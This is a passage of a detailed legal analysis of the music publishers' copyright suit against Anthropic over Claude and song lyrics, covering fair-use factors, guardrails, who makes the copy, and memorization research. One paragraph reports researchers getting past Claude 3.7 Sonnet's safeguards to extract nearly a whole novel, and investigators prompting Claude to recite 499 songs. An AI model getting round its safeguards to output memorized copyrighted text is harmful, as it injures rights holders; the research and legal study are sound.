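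That description of *Bartz* isn't quite fair. Alsup had evidence about the plaintiffs' kind of book in particular. He accepted that Anthropic valued such books most highly, that it wanted their creative expression, and that it could have trained its models without them by spending more on staff writers and computing. He still found the use transformative. If anything, the book plaintiffs showed a closer link between their works and Claude's abilities than the publishers have shown for lyrics, except for Claude's ability to produce lyrics.

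MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it used the lyrics "along with billions of other copyrighted works". That reply fits what Alsup said in discussing the amount copied. Judge Lee would mostly have to disagree with him to accept the publishers' objection.

The publishers could argue one exception more fully. Alsup noted that later steps in refining the models were not at issue, so his order doesn't cover the kind of finetuning data that the publishers cite. Judge Lee could accept everything Alsup said about learning from text and still find that rewarding a model for correct lyrics has a less transformative purpose. The publishers would have to show that the finetuning examples made a real difference to Claude.

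#### Commercial purpose

The complaint about commercial purpose is stronger against Alsup than against Chhabria. Alsup mentioned early in his order that Claude brought in over a billion dollars a year, but he didn't discuss commercial use when he explained why training was transformative under the first factor. He discussed it only later, when he considered the conversion of print books into digital files, and called a copier's commercial status "indicative, not dispositive". Since *Warhol* requires judges to weigh commercial use against the difference in purpose, this omission is a gap in his reasoning.

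Chhabria agreed that Meta's use was commercial, noting that the company expected its generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. But he concluded that the use was so transformative that its commercial purpose didn't tip the first fair-use factor against Meta.

Anthropic can rely on that conclusion and on *Campbell*'s rule about commercial use. The publishers have to answer that the use wasn't very transformative, which returns them to their other arguments. The facts hardly differ from those in *Bartz*, which involved the same company selling the same product. Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously since then, but copying that was fair when Claude had few customers doesn't become unfair because more people subscribe. On this point the publishers are asking Judge Lee to disagree with two of her colleagues about the law. She is free to do so, and she would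 have better reason to disagree with Alsup's treatment than with Chhabria's.

### Cases still waiting for a ruling

*Bartz* and *Kadrey* appear to be the only US decisions on whether training a generative language model is fair use. At least two more could come soon.

In *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, authors are suing Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML over models trained on pirated books. Judge Charles Breyer, who sits in the same district as Judge Lee, was due to hear the companies' motion for summary judgment on 30 October 2026, according to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). Judge Lee's second hearing was the same day. Judge Breyer appears not to have ruled by early December. A third decision from the district wouldn't bind Judge Lee, but it would carry some weight with her. Because the case is about books, the decision would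 probably be more useful to her on training than on models reciting lyrics.

The other is a group of suits against OpenAI by authors and newspapers, before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), published by the tech trade group on 3 November, described them as the "latest and most important opportunity" to settle the question. OpenAI has asked for summary judgment on fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief against it, arguing that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* and that *Warhol* has significantly undermined the older fair-use decisions. The music publishers and Anthropic are having much the same argument.

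The OpenAI suits resemble the lyrics case more closely than the two book cases do, because the plaintiffs complain about output as well as training. *The New York Times* says that ChatGPT reproduced its articles nearly word for word. In October 2025 Stein let a group of authors pursue a claim that ChatGPT's output infringed their books, though he assumed their allegations were true and didn't decide whether fair use excused the output. If he rules before Judge Lee, his treatment of memorized articles may be the closest American guide she has. Articles are longer than songs, but people might ask a chatbot for either instead of going to the licensed source.

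### A German ruling on song lyrics

The ruling on the most similar works is German. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich decided *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics because they had memorized them, that both these copies and the output infringed, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the output. German law has a list of specific exceptions instead of a general fair-use test. OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyze them, but the court said it didn't cover storing the lyrics in a model. The court didn't have to weigh how transformative the training was, so the decision,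 which OpenAI could appeal, is little help to the publishers on the first factor. It's more useful to them as an example of how easily a model can memorize a popular song, and of a court rejecting the argument that the user makes the copy.

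## Whether training and output are one use or two

The publishers say their case differs from the one Judge Alsup decided in *Bartz* because here the model gave protected text to its users. How much that matters to the training depends on what counts as "the use" a judge has to assess. Anthropic says that training Claude on a lyric is one use and that each reply Claude later writes is another, with its own purpose. The publishers say that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics to get lyrics out of it, and that infringing output therefore shows the training's purpose.

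### Both sides rely on *Warhol*

Under *Warhol*, judges must examine the specific use that the copyright owner complains about. Anthropic's September brief, as PayAuthors summarizes it, argues that the publishers break this rule by treating training and output as one use. In a brief supporting Anthropic, copyright law professors Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet compare training to Andy Warhol's making of the Prince pictures in 1984, and Claude's replies to later uses of the pictures, such as selling or displaying them. The Supreme Court ruled only on one later license of the pictures.

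The comparison is a good reason to keep training and output apart. But the use that the Court did judge failed the first factor, so each use still has to be fair by itself. A reply that recites a whole song has a very weak claim to fair use.

The professors call the outputs separate uses on the condition that Anthropic has put "reasonable guardrails" in place. So even a brief on Anthropic's side makes the argument depend partly on how good the guardrails were, which the parties dispute.

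The publishers' best answer is that training has no point without output. Warhol's pictures could be displayed for 30 years without being licensed, but a model is worthless if it never produces output. The Copyright Office took a similar view in its 2025 report, which said that training is rarely the ultimate purpose and that courts should consider the overall use. Judge Chhabria's reasoning in *Kadrey* also helps the publishers. He judged Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was training, and a court could easily extend that reasoning to judge training by its own ultimate purpose.

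However, if output is evidence of the purpose of training, then all of Claude's output is, and most of it has nothing to do with songs. Treating training and output as one use therefore isn't enough for the publishers to win. They also have to persuade Judge Lee to look only at the output that involves lyrics.

Neither side has been entirely consistent about whether training and output are one use or two. According to Knowing Machines' *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, the publishers originally alleged direct infringement at three stages: when Anthropic collected the lyrics, when it finetuned the model and when Claude produced copies. They can defend the change in their position, since a copyright owner may sue over each copy and still say that all the copies served one purpose. In *Bartz*, Anthropic defended its library of pirated books as a step toward training. Judge Alsup asked in his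 *Order on Fair Use* whether "any of the uses" were fair, judged the library separately and ruled against Anthropic on it. Anthropic now wants Judge Lee to separate uses in the same way.

The most sensible approach is probably for a judge to treat training and output as separate uses but still accept output as evidence of what the training was for. The appeals court did something similar in *Sega*, where it excused the intermediate copies partly because of the games they led to. A few recited songs among billions of replies would be weak evidence that Anthropic trained Claude to recite, but the evidence would be much stronger if the model reliably supplied lyrics to anyone who asked, with nothing to stop it.

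### One song, four requests

Don McLean's "American Pie" is one of the songs the publishers mention in their briefs. Anthropic's software saves web pages that contain the lyrics, strips out the menus and trains Claude on the text along with the rest of the training data. The publishers say that Anthropic has already infringed at this point, before any user has seen any output, because it copied the song so that Claude could supply it. Anthropic says that it has made fair use of a tiny part of a huge collection, to help Claude learn language.

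Now suppose that four people use Claude.

In the first example, someone asks Claude for the lyrics to "American Pie" and gets them. The publishers call this verbatim output made by Anthropic and say it proves what the training was for. They say no fair-use defense is available for such output, citing a 1985 Supreme Court case in which a magazine lost after copying about 300 words from a manuscript of more than 200,000. Anthropic says that the person who asked made the copy, that this is a different use from training, and that its guardrails are meant to prevent it.

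The second request is for a mash-up of "American Pie" and "What a Wonderful World". The publishers consider the result an unlicensed commercial remix, of a kind they already license to others. Anthropic can again argue that the user caused it, and also that some mash-ups are themselves fair use.

The third user wants a new song about the death of Buddy Holly, the subject of "American Pie". If Claude writes something original, both sides agree that nobody has copied McLean's words. Anthropic would cite the song as new content and evidence that training is transformative, while the publishers would count it as market harm because a synthetic lyric competes with human songwriters.

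But Claude might return lines from "American Pie" instead. The publishers alleged in their 2023 complaint that it did this when asked for a song on this subject. They call such a reply infringing output that the user never requested. This is the most awkward of the four requests for Anthropic, because it is hard to say that someone chose to copy a song they hadn't mentioned and might not recognize.

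The fourth example is a request for code to sort a list of customers. Both sides agree that the code infringes no song. The publishers say the example is irrelevant because nothing connects "American Pie" to the code, while Anthropic says the example shows what training is for.

Anthropic made one set of training copies for all four people. If each reply is a separate use, Judge Lee can find the first reply unlawful and the training lawful. If the training and the replies are all one use, she has to decide how much the first reply counts against the fourth.

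### What the publishers' tests found

The strongest evidence about output from Concord Music Group and the other publishers is still that their investigators got Claude to recite all 499 works by asking directly. The publishers say Claude often named the song it was copying.

Robert Leonard, the publishers' linguistics expert, found "substantially verbatim overlap" with the originals. The overlap matters because copyright allows two people to write the same line independently. The publishers argue that the texts are "strikingly similar", a legal term for a likeness so close that only copying can explain it. They are almost certainly right, because nobody independently writes the complete lyrics to 499 existing songs.

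There is less evidence that Claude reproduced lyrics users hadn't requested. The publishers say that Claude also reproduced their lyrics in response to "dozens" of indirect requests and requests for derivative works. Some of those users, such as any who asked for a mash-up, would have expected to see the original lyrics. So Claude may have inserted unwanted lyrics in only a small number of replies, although even a few would show that it could happen.

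It's also unclear how hard the investigators had to try. By May 2025 the publishers had handed over the nearly 5,000 prompt-output pairs they relied on in their pleadings, about ten for each song, according to Midpage's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). They withheld the rest, and the court refused Anthropic's request for all of them because the law generally protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. In December 2025 Anthropic asked again for the investigators' prompts and outputs. Atkins (2025) reported in *Anthropic Seeks Music Publishers' Claude IP Testing Data* that the publishers called this an overbroad third attempt to get protected material.

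The tests show that Claude had memorized the songs, but without a record of the missing attempts, they can't show how easily an ordinary fan could have got the lyrics. If Claude recited each song the first time an investigator asked, a fan would probably have got them too. If it took 20 attempts per song, most fans would have given up and used a search engine.

Anthropic argues, as PayAuthors reports, that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs, but no public count supports this. The company has made a similar complaint against BMG, another music company suing it over lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), Anthropic says all six of BMG's examples of output come from a 2023 declaration by the investigator in the 499-song case. BMG may have reused them because new examples are hard to find, or only because these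 were already public and easy to reuse.

The publishers reply that it doesn't matter who prompted Claude. They cite lower-court decisions that held defendants liable for giving copyrighted works to the owner's investigator. This argument makes sense if Anthropic makes the copies, since a shop that sells pirated discs is still liable when a customer is a detective. It is weaker if the person entering the prompt makes the copies, because the publishers' agents can hardly infringe the publishers' copyrights.

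### What ordinary users asked for

In March 2025, Judge Lee dismissed the publishers' claims about users, partly because they hadn't shown that any user other than their own agents had generated copies of their lyrics, as Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains. The publishers then cited Anthropic's records, alleging that the word "lyric" appeared in more than 170,000 records of prompts and outputs over nine days in 2023, shortly before they sued, according to Complete Music Update (2025).

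The publishers say that many of these records show people asking for their songs and getting them. Some probably do, but the count is a poor measure of copying because the word "lyric" also appears when somebody asks for a birthday song, asks what a line means, or gets a refusal that mentions lyrics. The count shows only that people used Claude for tasks involving songs.

A random sample of conversations would be far more informative, and in 2025 the court ordered one containing 5 million prompts and outputs, with a margin of error of about 11.3%. The publishers had wanted 5%, and Anthropic had said 25% was enough.

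These must be relative margins, since about 75 records would be enough to estimate a share to within 11.3 percentage points. For rare events, the relative margin at the usual 95% confidence is roughly 1.96/√*k*, where *k* is the number of relevant records in the sample. A margin of 11.3% therefore implies about 300 relevant records in 5 million, or one in 17,000.

That is an inference about what the court expected to find, not a result. It also covers records related to lyrics, only some of which would be verbatim copies. Even if only one conversation in 100,000 contained a copied lyric, a service with 10 million conversations a day would produce 100 copies daily. Public reports of the case don't give the rate found in the sample, though it would be the most useful evidence for deciding whether Claude worked as a lyrics service.

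The publishers allege that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, asked Claude for the words to Bob Dylan's "Desolation Row", one of the works in the lawsuit. A single request isn't evidence of a business plan, and it may have been a test. But Anthropic can't easily blame the user for any copy that resulted, because the user would have been one of its own executives.

### Guardrails, and what Amodei said

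Guardrails may change how a model answers, or check a request or a reply before anything reaches the user. Even when they work perfectly, the model can still have memorized "American Pie".

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had copyright guardrails before the publishers sued in October 2023. Both could be partly right if Anthropic had general measures before the lawsuit and added specific ones for lyrics afterward.

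Pillsbury (2024) dates the agreement on guardrails to 30 December 2024, a few weeks before the court approved it. According to Loeb & Loeb, Anthropic agreed to maintain the guardrails it already had on its current models.

Anthropic argues that it can't have trained Claude to supply lyrics, since it built guardrails to stop Claude from doing so. This argument would be strong if the guardrails dated from Claude's first release in March 2023, but it is weak if Anthropic added them after the lawsuit, because a company may start blocking lyrics just to avoid losing in court. The expert analysis that calls the guardrails "extremely effective" has the same weakness, since it assesses the current ones.

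The publishers infer that Anthropic could have prevented the copying earlier and chose not to. According to PayAuthors, they also argue that guardrails prove Anthropic controls what Claude writes. The first inference is fair if the late date is right, though the delay suggests carelessness at least as much as a plan to distribute lyrics.

Anthropic's motion in the BMG case suggests that it also considers the date important. It has asked Judge Lee to dismiss BMG's claim about output only for models released after the publishers sued in October 2023, and it points out that BMG itself says later models have stronger guardrails. The hearing is set for 24 February 2027. Leaving out the older models suggests that Anthropic thinks they are harder to defend at this stage, though it isn't an admission.

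Dario Amodei's statements are the clearest common ground. He testified that it is "against the law" for models to output copyrighted content, and he said publicly that "everyone agrees the models shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content." The publishers treat these remarks as a concession that Anthropic has no fair-use defense for recited lyrics. The remarks do make such a defense harder to argue.

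The remarks help the publishers little in the larger dispute. Amodei limited his public statement to verbatim output, so he conceded nothing about mash-ups or new songs. Someone can consistently believe that training on lyrics is lawful and reciting them is not, which is roughly the two-use position.

### Who makes the copy?

Even if Claude's reply contains a whole song, Anthropic infringes directly only if its own volitional conduct caused the copying. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Lee, applied this rule to Giganews, a company whose users posted pirated pictures on its servers. Giganews's system automatically stored the files and passed them on, and the court held that the company had not directly infringed.

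Two years later, in *VHT v. Zillow*, the same court said that a company acts with volition if it exercises control beyond the general operation of its service, selects the material, or instigates the copying. Zillow, a property website, was directly liable for some photos that its staff had selected and tagged, but not for photos that its system handled automatically.

The publishers say Anthropic meets this test because it selected the lyrics for its training data and set up the system that distributes them. They also quote a 2021 decision about Redbubble, an online marketplace, in which a trial judge held that automated steps can be volitional when the company designed its software to perform them.

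Anthropic's best precedent is probably *Fox v. Dish* (2014), another decision of the appeals court. Dish supplied a recorder that could save every prime-time show on the four big networks. Customers switched this feature on, but Dish decided which networks and hours it covered. The court still held that the customer, not Dish, made the copies. A person who types "give me the lyrics to 'American Pie'" seems to cause the copying at least as directly as someone who switches on a recorder.

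But the recorder copied a broadcast that was already coming into the customer's home, and a photocopier copies whatever the customer brings to the shop. A Claude user supplies only a song title, and the lyrics come from the model that Anthropic trained. Justice Antonin Scalia drew this distinction in a 2014 dissent about television streaming. He wrote that video-on-demand services respond automatically to users, as photocopiers do, but that "they choose the content". Netflix can't shift responsibility for a pirated film to the subscriber who plays it.

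Whether Anthropic "chose" the lyrics is debatable. It says it collected text from the public web without seeking out lyrics, which is very different from picking films for a catalog. But Anthropic, not its users, decided what went into the training data.

This part of the publishers' case depends on connecting training to output, because the selection they point to happened during training. If Judge Lee treats the two as wholly separate, the publishers need evidence that Anthropic chose or controlled the replies themselves, which is one reason they rely on guardrails. A company that decides which replies get through has more control than the owner of a photocopier. But courts may be reluctant to hold a company responsible for infringement because it tried to prevent it, since companies would then be safer not trying.

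The answer may also vary with the request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation stresses the role of "users choosing and pushing those buttons", and quotes a scholar's account of people prompting repeatedly until they get what they had in mind. That account fits someone who works on a mash-up for an hour, but it fits poorly when someone types a song title and receives several hundred words of finished lyrics. Anthropic's argument is weakest for lyrics that a user never requested, and the publishers point out that it would make people infringers for copying they "could not control".

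Because the publishers dropped their claims about users, Anthropic owes nothing for the output in this case if Judge Lee decides that users make the copies, however much of it infringes. Lee and Tushnet emphasize this point. The output would still be relevant to whether training is fair use, because the fourth factor is the effect of a use on the market for the song, and a lyrics site loses the same visitor whether the visitor or Anthropic is legally responsible for the copy.

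### How much text commercial models memorize

Studies of other works suggest that models rarely repeat long passages in everyday use but can store a few famous works almost in full.

The best public figures on verbatim repetition in everyday use come from the news publishers' case against OpenAI in New York. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases involving the plaintiffs' articles, or about one in 830,000. Experts for *The New York Times* and a group of daily newspapers found almost the same rate. The longest passages identified were 29 and 43 words.

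Deliberate testing produced more, but still not much. The news publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, some on versions of the models that the public couldn't use. OpenAI says they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those works.

These numbers help Anthropic only a little. Hit songs are easier to memorize than news articles, most of which appear on a few websites and are soon forgotten. The publishers' investigators got lyrics from Claude for 100% of the songs the publishers list. That figure isn't directly comparable, because the publishers may have chosen songs that Claude was likely to know.

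Research on books shows how much a work's popularity affects memorization. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues studied Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights are public. It had memorized about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the figure was 0.13%.

Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). After getting past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, they recovered nearly 96% of the same Harry Potter novel from it, almost word for word. They recovered about 77% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

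The result shows that a model can keep a long text almost intact while its safeguards hide it. If a Claude model could hold most of a novel, it would not be surprising if one could also hold 499 songs. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a month after the court approved the agreement on guardrails, but the result doesn't show that the guardrails for lyrics failed, because the researchers were trying to extract books and made an effort that few users would.

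The research mostly favors Anthropic in the dispute over purpose. Four companies trained models on enormous amounts of text, and at least three of their models memorized much of the same bestseller, presumably without anyone planning to supply free copies of it. Memorization seems to be a common by-product of training on popular text. But this also means a developer can expect its model to memorize famous songs, so it takes a foreseeable risk by releasing the model without guardrails.

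### The possible outcomes

Judge Lee complained at the second hearing that she couldn't get clear answers about categories of output. She has at least four ways to combine these questions. In the table, "proved" means the publishers show both that Claude's output infringed and that Anthropic made the copies.

| | Infringing output proved | Infringing output not proved |
|---|---|---|
| **One use** | The output counts directly against the training. The publishers could win on both, unless Claude's other uses outweigh the copying. | The judge assesses training by what Claude lawfully produces. The case looks more like *Bartz*, and the publishers rely mainly on synthetic lyrics and lost licenses. |
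| **Two uses** | Anthropic can win on training and still owe damages for output. | Anthropic wins on output, and the training stands or falls on its own purpose and its effect on the market. |

In the right-hand column, the publishers might fail either because Claude's replies didn't infringe, which is hard to believe of the recited songs, or because users made the copies. In the second case, the evidence that Claude recites lyrics remains, and a judge who treats training and output as one use could still weigh it against fair use for the training.

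The choice also affects timing. If training and output are two uses, Lee can rule on training now, even if the output has to go to trial over disputed facts about guardrails or users' requests. If they are one use, those disputes could delay the ruling on training too.

Whether training and output count as one use or two may affect what Anthropic has to do afterward more than it affects damages. A copyright owner gets one award of statutory damages per work, however many times the defendant infringed it. If the publishers prove infringing output for all 499 songs, the maximum award is the same whether or not the training was fair. But a company that loses only on output can keep training on lyrics as long as its guardrails prevent infringing output, while one that loses on training may have to pay for a license or leave the lyrics out.

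## Whether Anthropic needed the lyrics, and needed them whole

Judge Lee has to consider what kind of work Anthropic copied, and how much of it, before she turns to the market for lyrics. The publishers should win easily on the kind of work, but that probably won't help them much. The amount is harder, because a copier may take only what its purpose reasonably requires. Anthropic says it needed nearly all the text on the public web but had no particular need for songs.

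### Creative works

The second factor protects creative writing more than facts. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court put Roy Orbison's song near the core of what copyright is meant to protect. Concord Music Group and the other publishers also quote *Leadsinger*, the karaoke case: "song lyrics fall within the core of copyright protection." Judge Lee has to follow *Leadsinger*, and the use of lyrics in AI training is no reason to treat them as factual.

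Anthropic can only try to reduce how much this factor counts against it. It can point out that the lyrics were already public, since courts give extra protection to work that an author hasn't yet released. In *Kelly*, the image-search case, the appeals court held that the factor only slightly favored a photographer whose pictures were already online.

Anthropic could also argue that Claude takes only unprotected patterns from a lyric, such as grammar and common rhymes. Meta made a similar argument in *Kadrey*, that it used the books only for their functional elements. Judge Chhabria rejected it because what a model learns about word choice and word order comes from the authors' creative choices. His reasoning applies at least as well to lyrics, whose creativity lies almost entirely in the choice and order of words.

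But courts seldom let this factor decide a case. Most fair-use disputes are about creative works, so it usually favors copyright owners, whether they win or lose. The Court said in *Campbell* that it was little help in parody cases, because parodists nearly always copy well-known creative works. In *Ross* it favored the defendant, Ross, because headnotes aren't very creative, but Ross still lost. Judge Alsup held in his *Order on Fair Use* that it went against Anthropic for every copy of every book, including the training copies he found fair.

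Judge Alsup thought the second fair-use factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, mainly helps a judge apply the other factors. For lyrics, it mostly affects how a judge weighs the amount taken, because copying a short, highly creative work takes a lot of protected expression in very few words.

### Copying the whole lyric

Judges compare what the defendant took with the whole work and then, more importantly, decide whether that amount was reasonable for the purpose. The comparison favors the publishers, who say Anthropic took all or nearly all of each lyric. Under binding precedent, copying an entire work counts against fair use.

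In his order, Alsup judged the amount of copying by its purpose. Anthropic had copied entire books both for training and for its permanent library. He found the amount reasonable for training. But Anthropic made the pirated library copies to have every book in case it proved useful, and for that purpose, he wrote, "almost any unauthorized copying would have been too much."

He gave two reasons for accepting the use of whole books in training. The first was that Anthropic needed billions of words for each model, which meant millions of books if it used only books, or hundreds of thousands if it mixed them with other text. The second was that no infringing text reached users. Here he relied on the Google Books decision, which held that the important amount is how much the copier makes available to the public as a competing substitute. In *Ross*, Judge Bibas also found that the amount favored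 Ross, because its users never saw a headnote.

Chhabria reasoned in *Kadrey* that models improve with more good text, so a whole book trains a model better than half a book.

These reasons are weaker for lyrics. Half of a 300-word lyric is 150 words, and no model would be noticeably worse without them. And if Claude recited whole songs to users, Anthropic can't say that no copied text reached them. In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office found whole-work copying less clearly justified for AI training than for Google's book search, but added that it may count less if the developer effectively limits what the model can output. So the dispute over when Anthropic's guardrails worked matters for this factor too.

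If Judge Lee accepts that the purpose was to teach Claude language, copying whole lyrics was probably reasonable, because developers train on whole web pages and would have to do extra work to cut them up. If she decides the purpose was to supply lyrics, Anthropic needed every word, but that hardly helps its defense, because a complete copy is the best substitute for the original. If the purpose was to teach Claude to write new songs, whole songs would be useful, because a model can't learn from isolated lines how a chorus returns after a verse. But she would first have to accept that this is a legitimate reason to copy songs.

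A developer can also train a model on a whole lyric without teaching it every token. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that ignores the model's errors on some tokens during training, for example one in every four, and skips the same ones each time a passage reappears. The model never learns those tokens, so it has to predict them when it recites the passage. A 200-token lyric would require 50 such predictions. If each had an 80% chance of being right, the chance of a perfect recitation would be 0.8 to the power of 50, or about one in 70,000. The researchers found little or no loss on standard tests of ability.

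This is a good argument that a company can get most of the benefit of a text without its model being able to recite it, but a weaker one that Anthropic copied too much in 2023, because the paper came out a year later. The method also wouldn't reduce the copying itself, since the software would still save and process the entire lyric.

### The two arguments about need

The publishers' argument about need, which PayAuthors summarizes from their August brief, rests on four premises:

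1. Under *Warhol*, a commercial copier whose purpose is the same as the original's, or very similar, needs some other justification.
2. Anthropic copied lyrics commercially, to supply lyrics.
3. To have a justification, a copier must need the particular work, as a parodist needs the song being mocked.
4. Anthropic says that it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics.

It follows that Anthropic had no justification, and the first factor goes against it.

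Anthropic's September reply, also summarized by PayAuthors, starts from the opposite account of the purpose:

1. Anthropic copied text to build a general-purpose model, which is a different purpose from a song's.
2. Such a model needs essentially all the text publicly available on the internet.
3. That text includes lyrics, so a company collecting it will get lyrics as a byproduct, without seeking them out.
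4. Copying that is reasonably necessary for a transformative purpose is fair, even if the copier could have done without any one work.

If all four are true, copying the lyrics was fair although none of them mattered individually.

#### Can both statements be true?

"We needed everything" and "we did not need these" can both be true, because a person can need a large group without needing any particular member. For example, a pollster may need a thousand respondents but not any specific one.

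The comparison also helps the publishers. A pollster who doesn't need any particular person can accept a refusal and call somebody else. The publishers say that Anthropic can likewise stop training on their lyrics, which it "insists is not necessary to its business anyway." Anthropic's best reply is that a court can't give the right to refuse only to the owners of 499 songs, and that if enough other owners refused too, Anthropic could lose most of the text it needs.

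The two statements do conflict if "essentially all" means that Anthropic could leave almost nothing out. That claim can't be right, because AI developers deliberately discard a great deal of text. The team behind the Falcon models removed almost 90% of the web documents it started with to build its RefinedWeb dataset in 2023. Anthropic says that its crawler skips sites whose owners tell it to stay away, and Alsup found that the company was able to delete a whole category of books from a training set. Anthropic needs an enormous and varied collection, and it can say so without claiming that it needed any particular song, such as "American Pie".

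#### What follows legally

The publishers' premise that a copier must need the particular work is too strong. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court said that a use may be justified if copying is "reasonably necessary to achieve the user's new purpose." Its example was parody, which does require a particular song, but the Court didn't limit the rule to parody. It also said that this kind of justification matters most when the two works share a purpose or when the copy might replace the original.

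The argument about need depends heavily on the argument about purpose. If Judge Lee finds that training had a clearly different purpose, Anthropic probably needs to show only that copying on this scale was reasonable. If she finds that Anthropic copied lyrics to supply lyrics, its lack of need is nearly enough to defeat the defense, because wanting a lot of text doesn't justify distributing someone's song. Need matters most if she finds that the purposes partly overlap, which is quite possible because the model both writes code and reproduces lyrics.

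Alsup faced nearly the same argument about books and thought it was the authors' stronger point. He wrote that fair use is strongest when a productive use requires borrowing from a specific work, and "falls to its nadir" when it doesn't, in which case the copier needs a particularly compelling justification. He still ruled for Anthropic, though he accepted that it could have trained on other books or on none. He explained that "reasonably necessary" doesn't mean strictly necessary, and that since Anthropic reasonably needed so many works, using any one of them was "about as reasonable as the next."

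That last step is doubtful for lyrics. The 499 works add very little to a model's general training, but a model is much more likely to reproduce a hit song in full than a novel. If two texts are equally useful, it is less reasonable to use the one with a much greater risk of infringing output.

Anthropic also had a better explanation for using books than for using lyrics, because it chose the books for the quality of their writing. By calling lyrics a byproduct, Anthropic gives up the claim that they were especially valuable and has to rely almost entirely on volume and variety.

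### Lyrics as a byproduct

The byproduct claim is fairly believable for the main stage of training. The publishers say Anthropic's sources included Common Crawl and The Pile. Neither is a lyrics collection, and none of The Pile's 22 datasets is devoted to songs. The claim is much less believable for finetuning, because if the publishers are right about the requests for lyrics in the finetuning data, someone put lyrics there deliberately.

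Even if the lyrics were a byproduct of collecting web text, Anthropic could probably have removed a large share of them by filtering out a list of web addresses, because much of the lyrics text online is on well-known lyrics sites. That filter would have missed lyrics quoted in blogs, forums and news stories, and nobody could have removed every line of every song.

There is some precedent for excusing a copier who picked up music by accident. In 1978 a federal court in New York ruled for ABC after its news crew filmed a street festival where a band was playing a copyrighted song. The crew wanted to film the festival and didn't need that song, and Anthropic makes a very similar argument about the web. But ABC broadcast only part of the song, as news, and its crew could hardly have filmed the festival without the music. Anthropic had time to filter the text it collected before training on it.

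### What a model loses without one kind of text

No published experiment appears to have removed song lyrics from a large model's training text and measured the result. The scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues allows a rough estimate. If a 500-billion-word collection included the lyrics of 10 million songs at 300 words each, the lyrics would total 3 billion words, or 0.6% of the collection, and removing them would raise the model's error by about 0.06%. That figure doesn't measure how well the model would still rhyme, explain an old song reference or write a birthday verse.

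Experiments on text other than lyrics show that a model's performance depends on the kind of text it is trained on as well as the amount. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained small models on The Pile, leaving out one type of source at a time. Leaving out broad web text or books hurt the models' ability to answer questions most. They concluded that varied sources are widely beneficial, which supports Anthropic's claim that it needed a diverse collection.

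In 2024, Norwegian researchers trained language models with and without copyrighted material to measure its effect. Books and newspapers improved the models' results on a range of Norwegian tests, but fiction may have made them slightly worse. Lyrics are more like fiction than like newspapers, so this is evidence that leaving them out of training would do little harm to a model's other abilities. The evidence is weak because standard tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, and a model could get worse at creative writing without scoring lower.

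*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) is the biggest challenge to "essentially all." Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on only public-domain and openly licensed text. The models roughly matched Meta's first two generations of Llama models of the same size, though they trailed on some tests of everyday common sense. So a developer can build a useful model without most of the copyrighted web. But these models were small and far less capable than Claude, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic could have built Claude this way.

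Removing extra copies of a text is an easier case. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on text without duplicates produced memorized passages about a tenth as often, and were as accurate or better. In 2022, Anthropic's own researchers found that repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times could make a model perform like one half its size. Repeated lyrics add up to far less text than that, so they probably didn't harm Claude in this way. But even if Anthropic reasonably needed one copy of "American Pie", it would have trouble explaining why it needed a hundred.

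Anthropic has made comparisons of this kind itself. According to Alsup's order in *Bartz*, it studied the effects of using more, fewer and different books. It also gave the authors a spreadsheet showing what went into its training mixes, then took it back, and Alsup held every such gap in the record against it. Anthropic still won on training, partly because the authors didn't dispute that a model needs a monumental volume of text. The music publishers can also accept that Claude needed hundreds of billions of words and still ask why any of those words had to come from their lyrics.

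## Harm to lyric licensing and to the market for training licenses

Even if Anthropic had good reasons to copy whole lyrics, it could still lose because of the copying's effect on the publishers' business. The fourth fair-use factor, which the Supreme Court in 1985 called "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use", covers this effect. The publishers say that Anthropic is depriving them of the license fees that websites and apps pay to show lyrics and the fees that AI companies pay to train on them.

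### The legal test

Under *Campbell*, a judge must consider how much the defendant harmed the market and what would happen to it if everyone were free to do the same.

Courts ask the second question because one copier rarely does measurable damage. A photographer loses little if one website uses her picture without paying the usual $50, but if every website could do it, nobody would buy a license from her. Concord Music Group and the other publishers cite *McGucken v. Pub Ocean* (2022), in which a website ran a photographer's pictures of a short-lived lake in Death Valley. They quote the Ninth Circuit's rule that a copyright owner "need only show" that the use would hurt the potential market if it became widespread.

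Both questions also cover the market for adaptations. But only substitution counts as harm, so a cruel parody might ruin a song's sales without doing any harm that copyright law recognizes. Under *Oracle*, judges also consider how the copying benefits the public, so Anthropic can again bring up Claude's uses in science and business.

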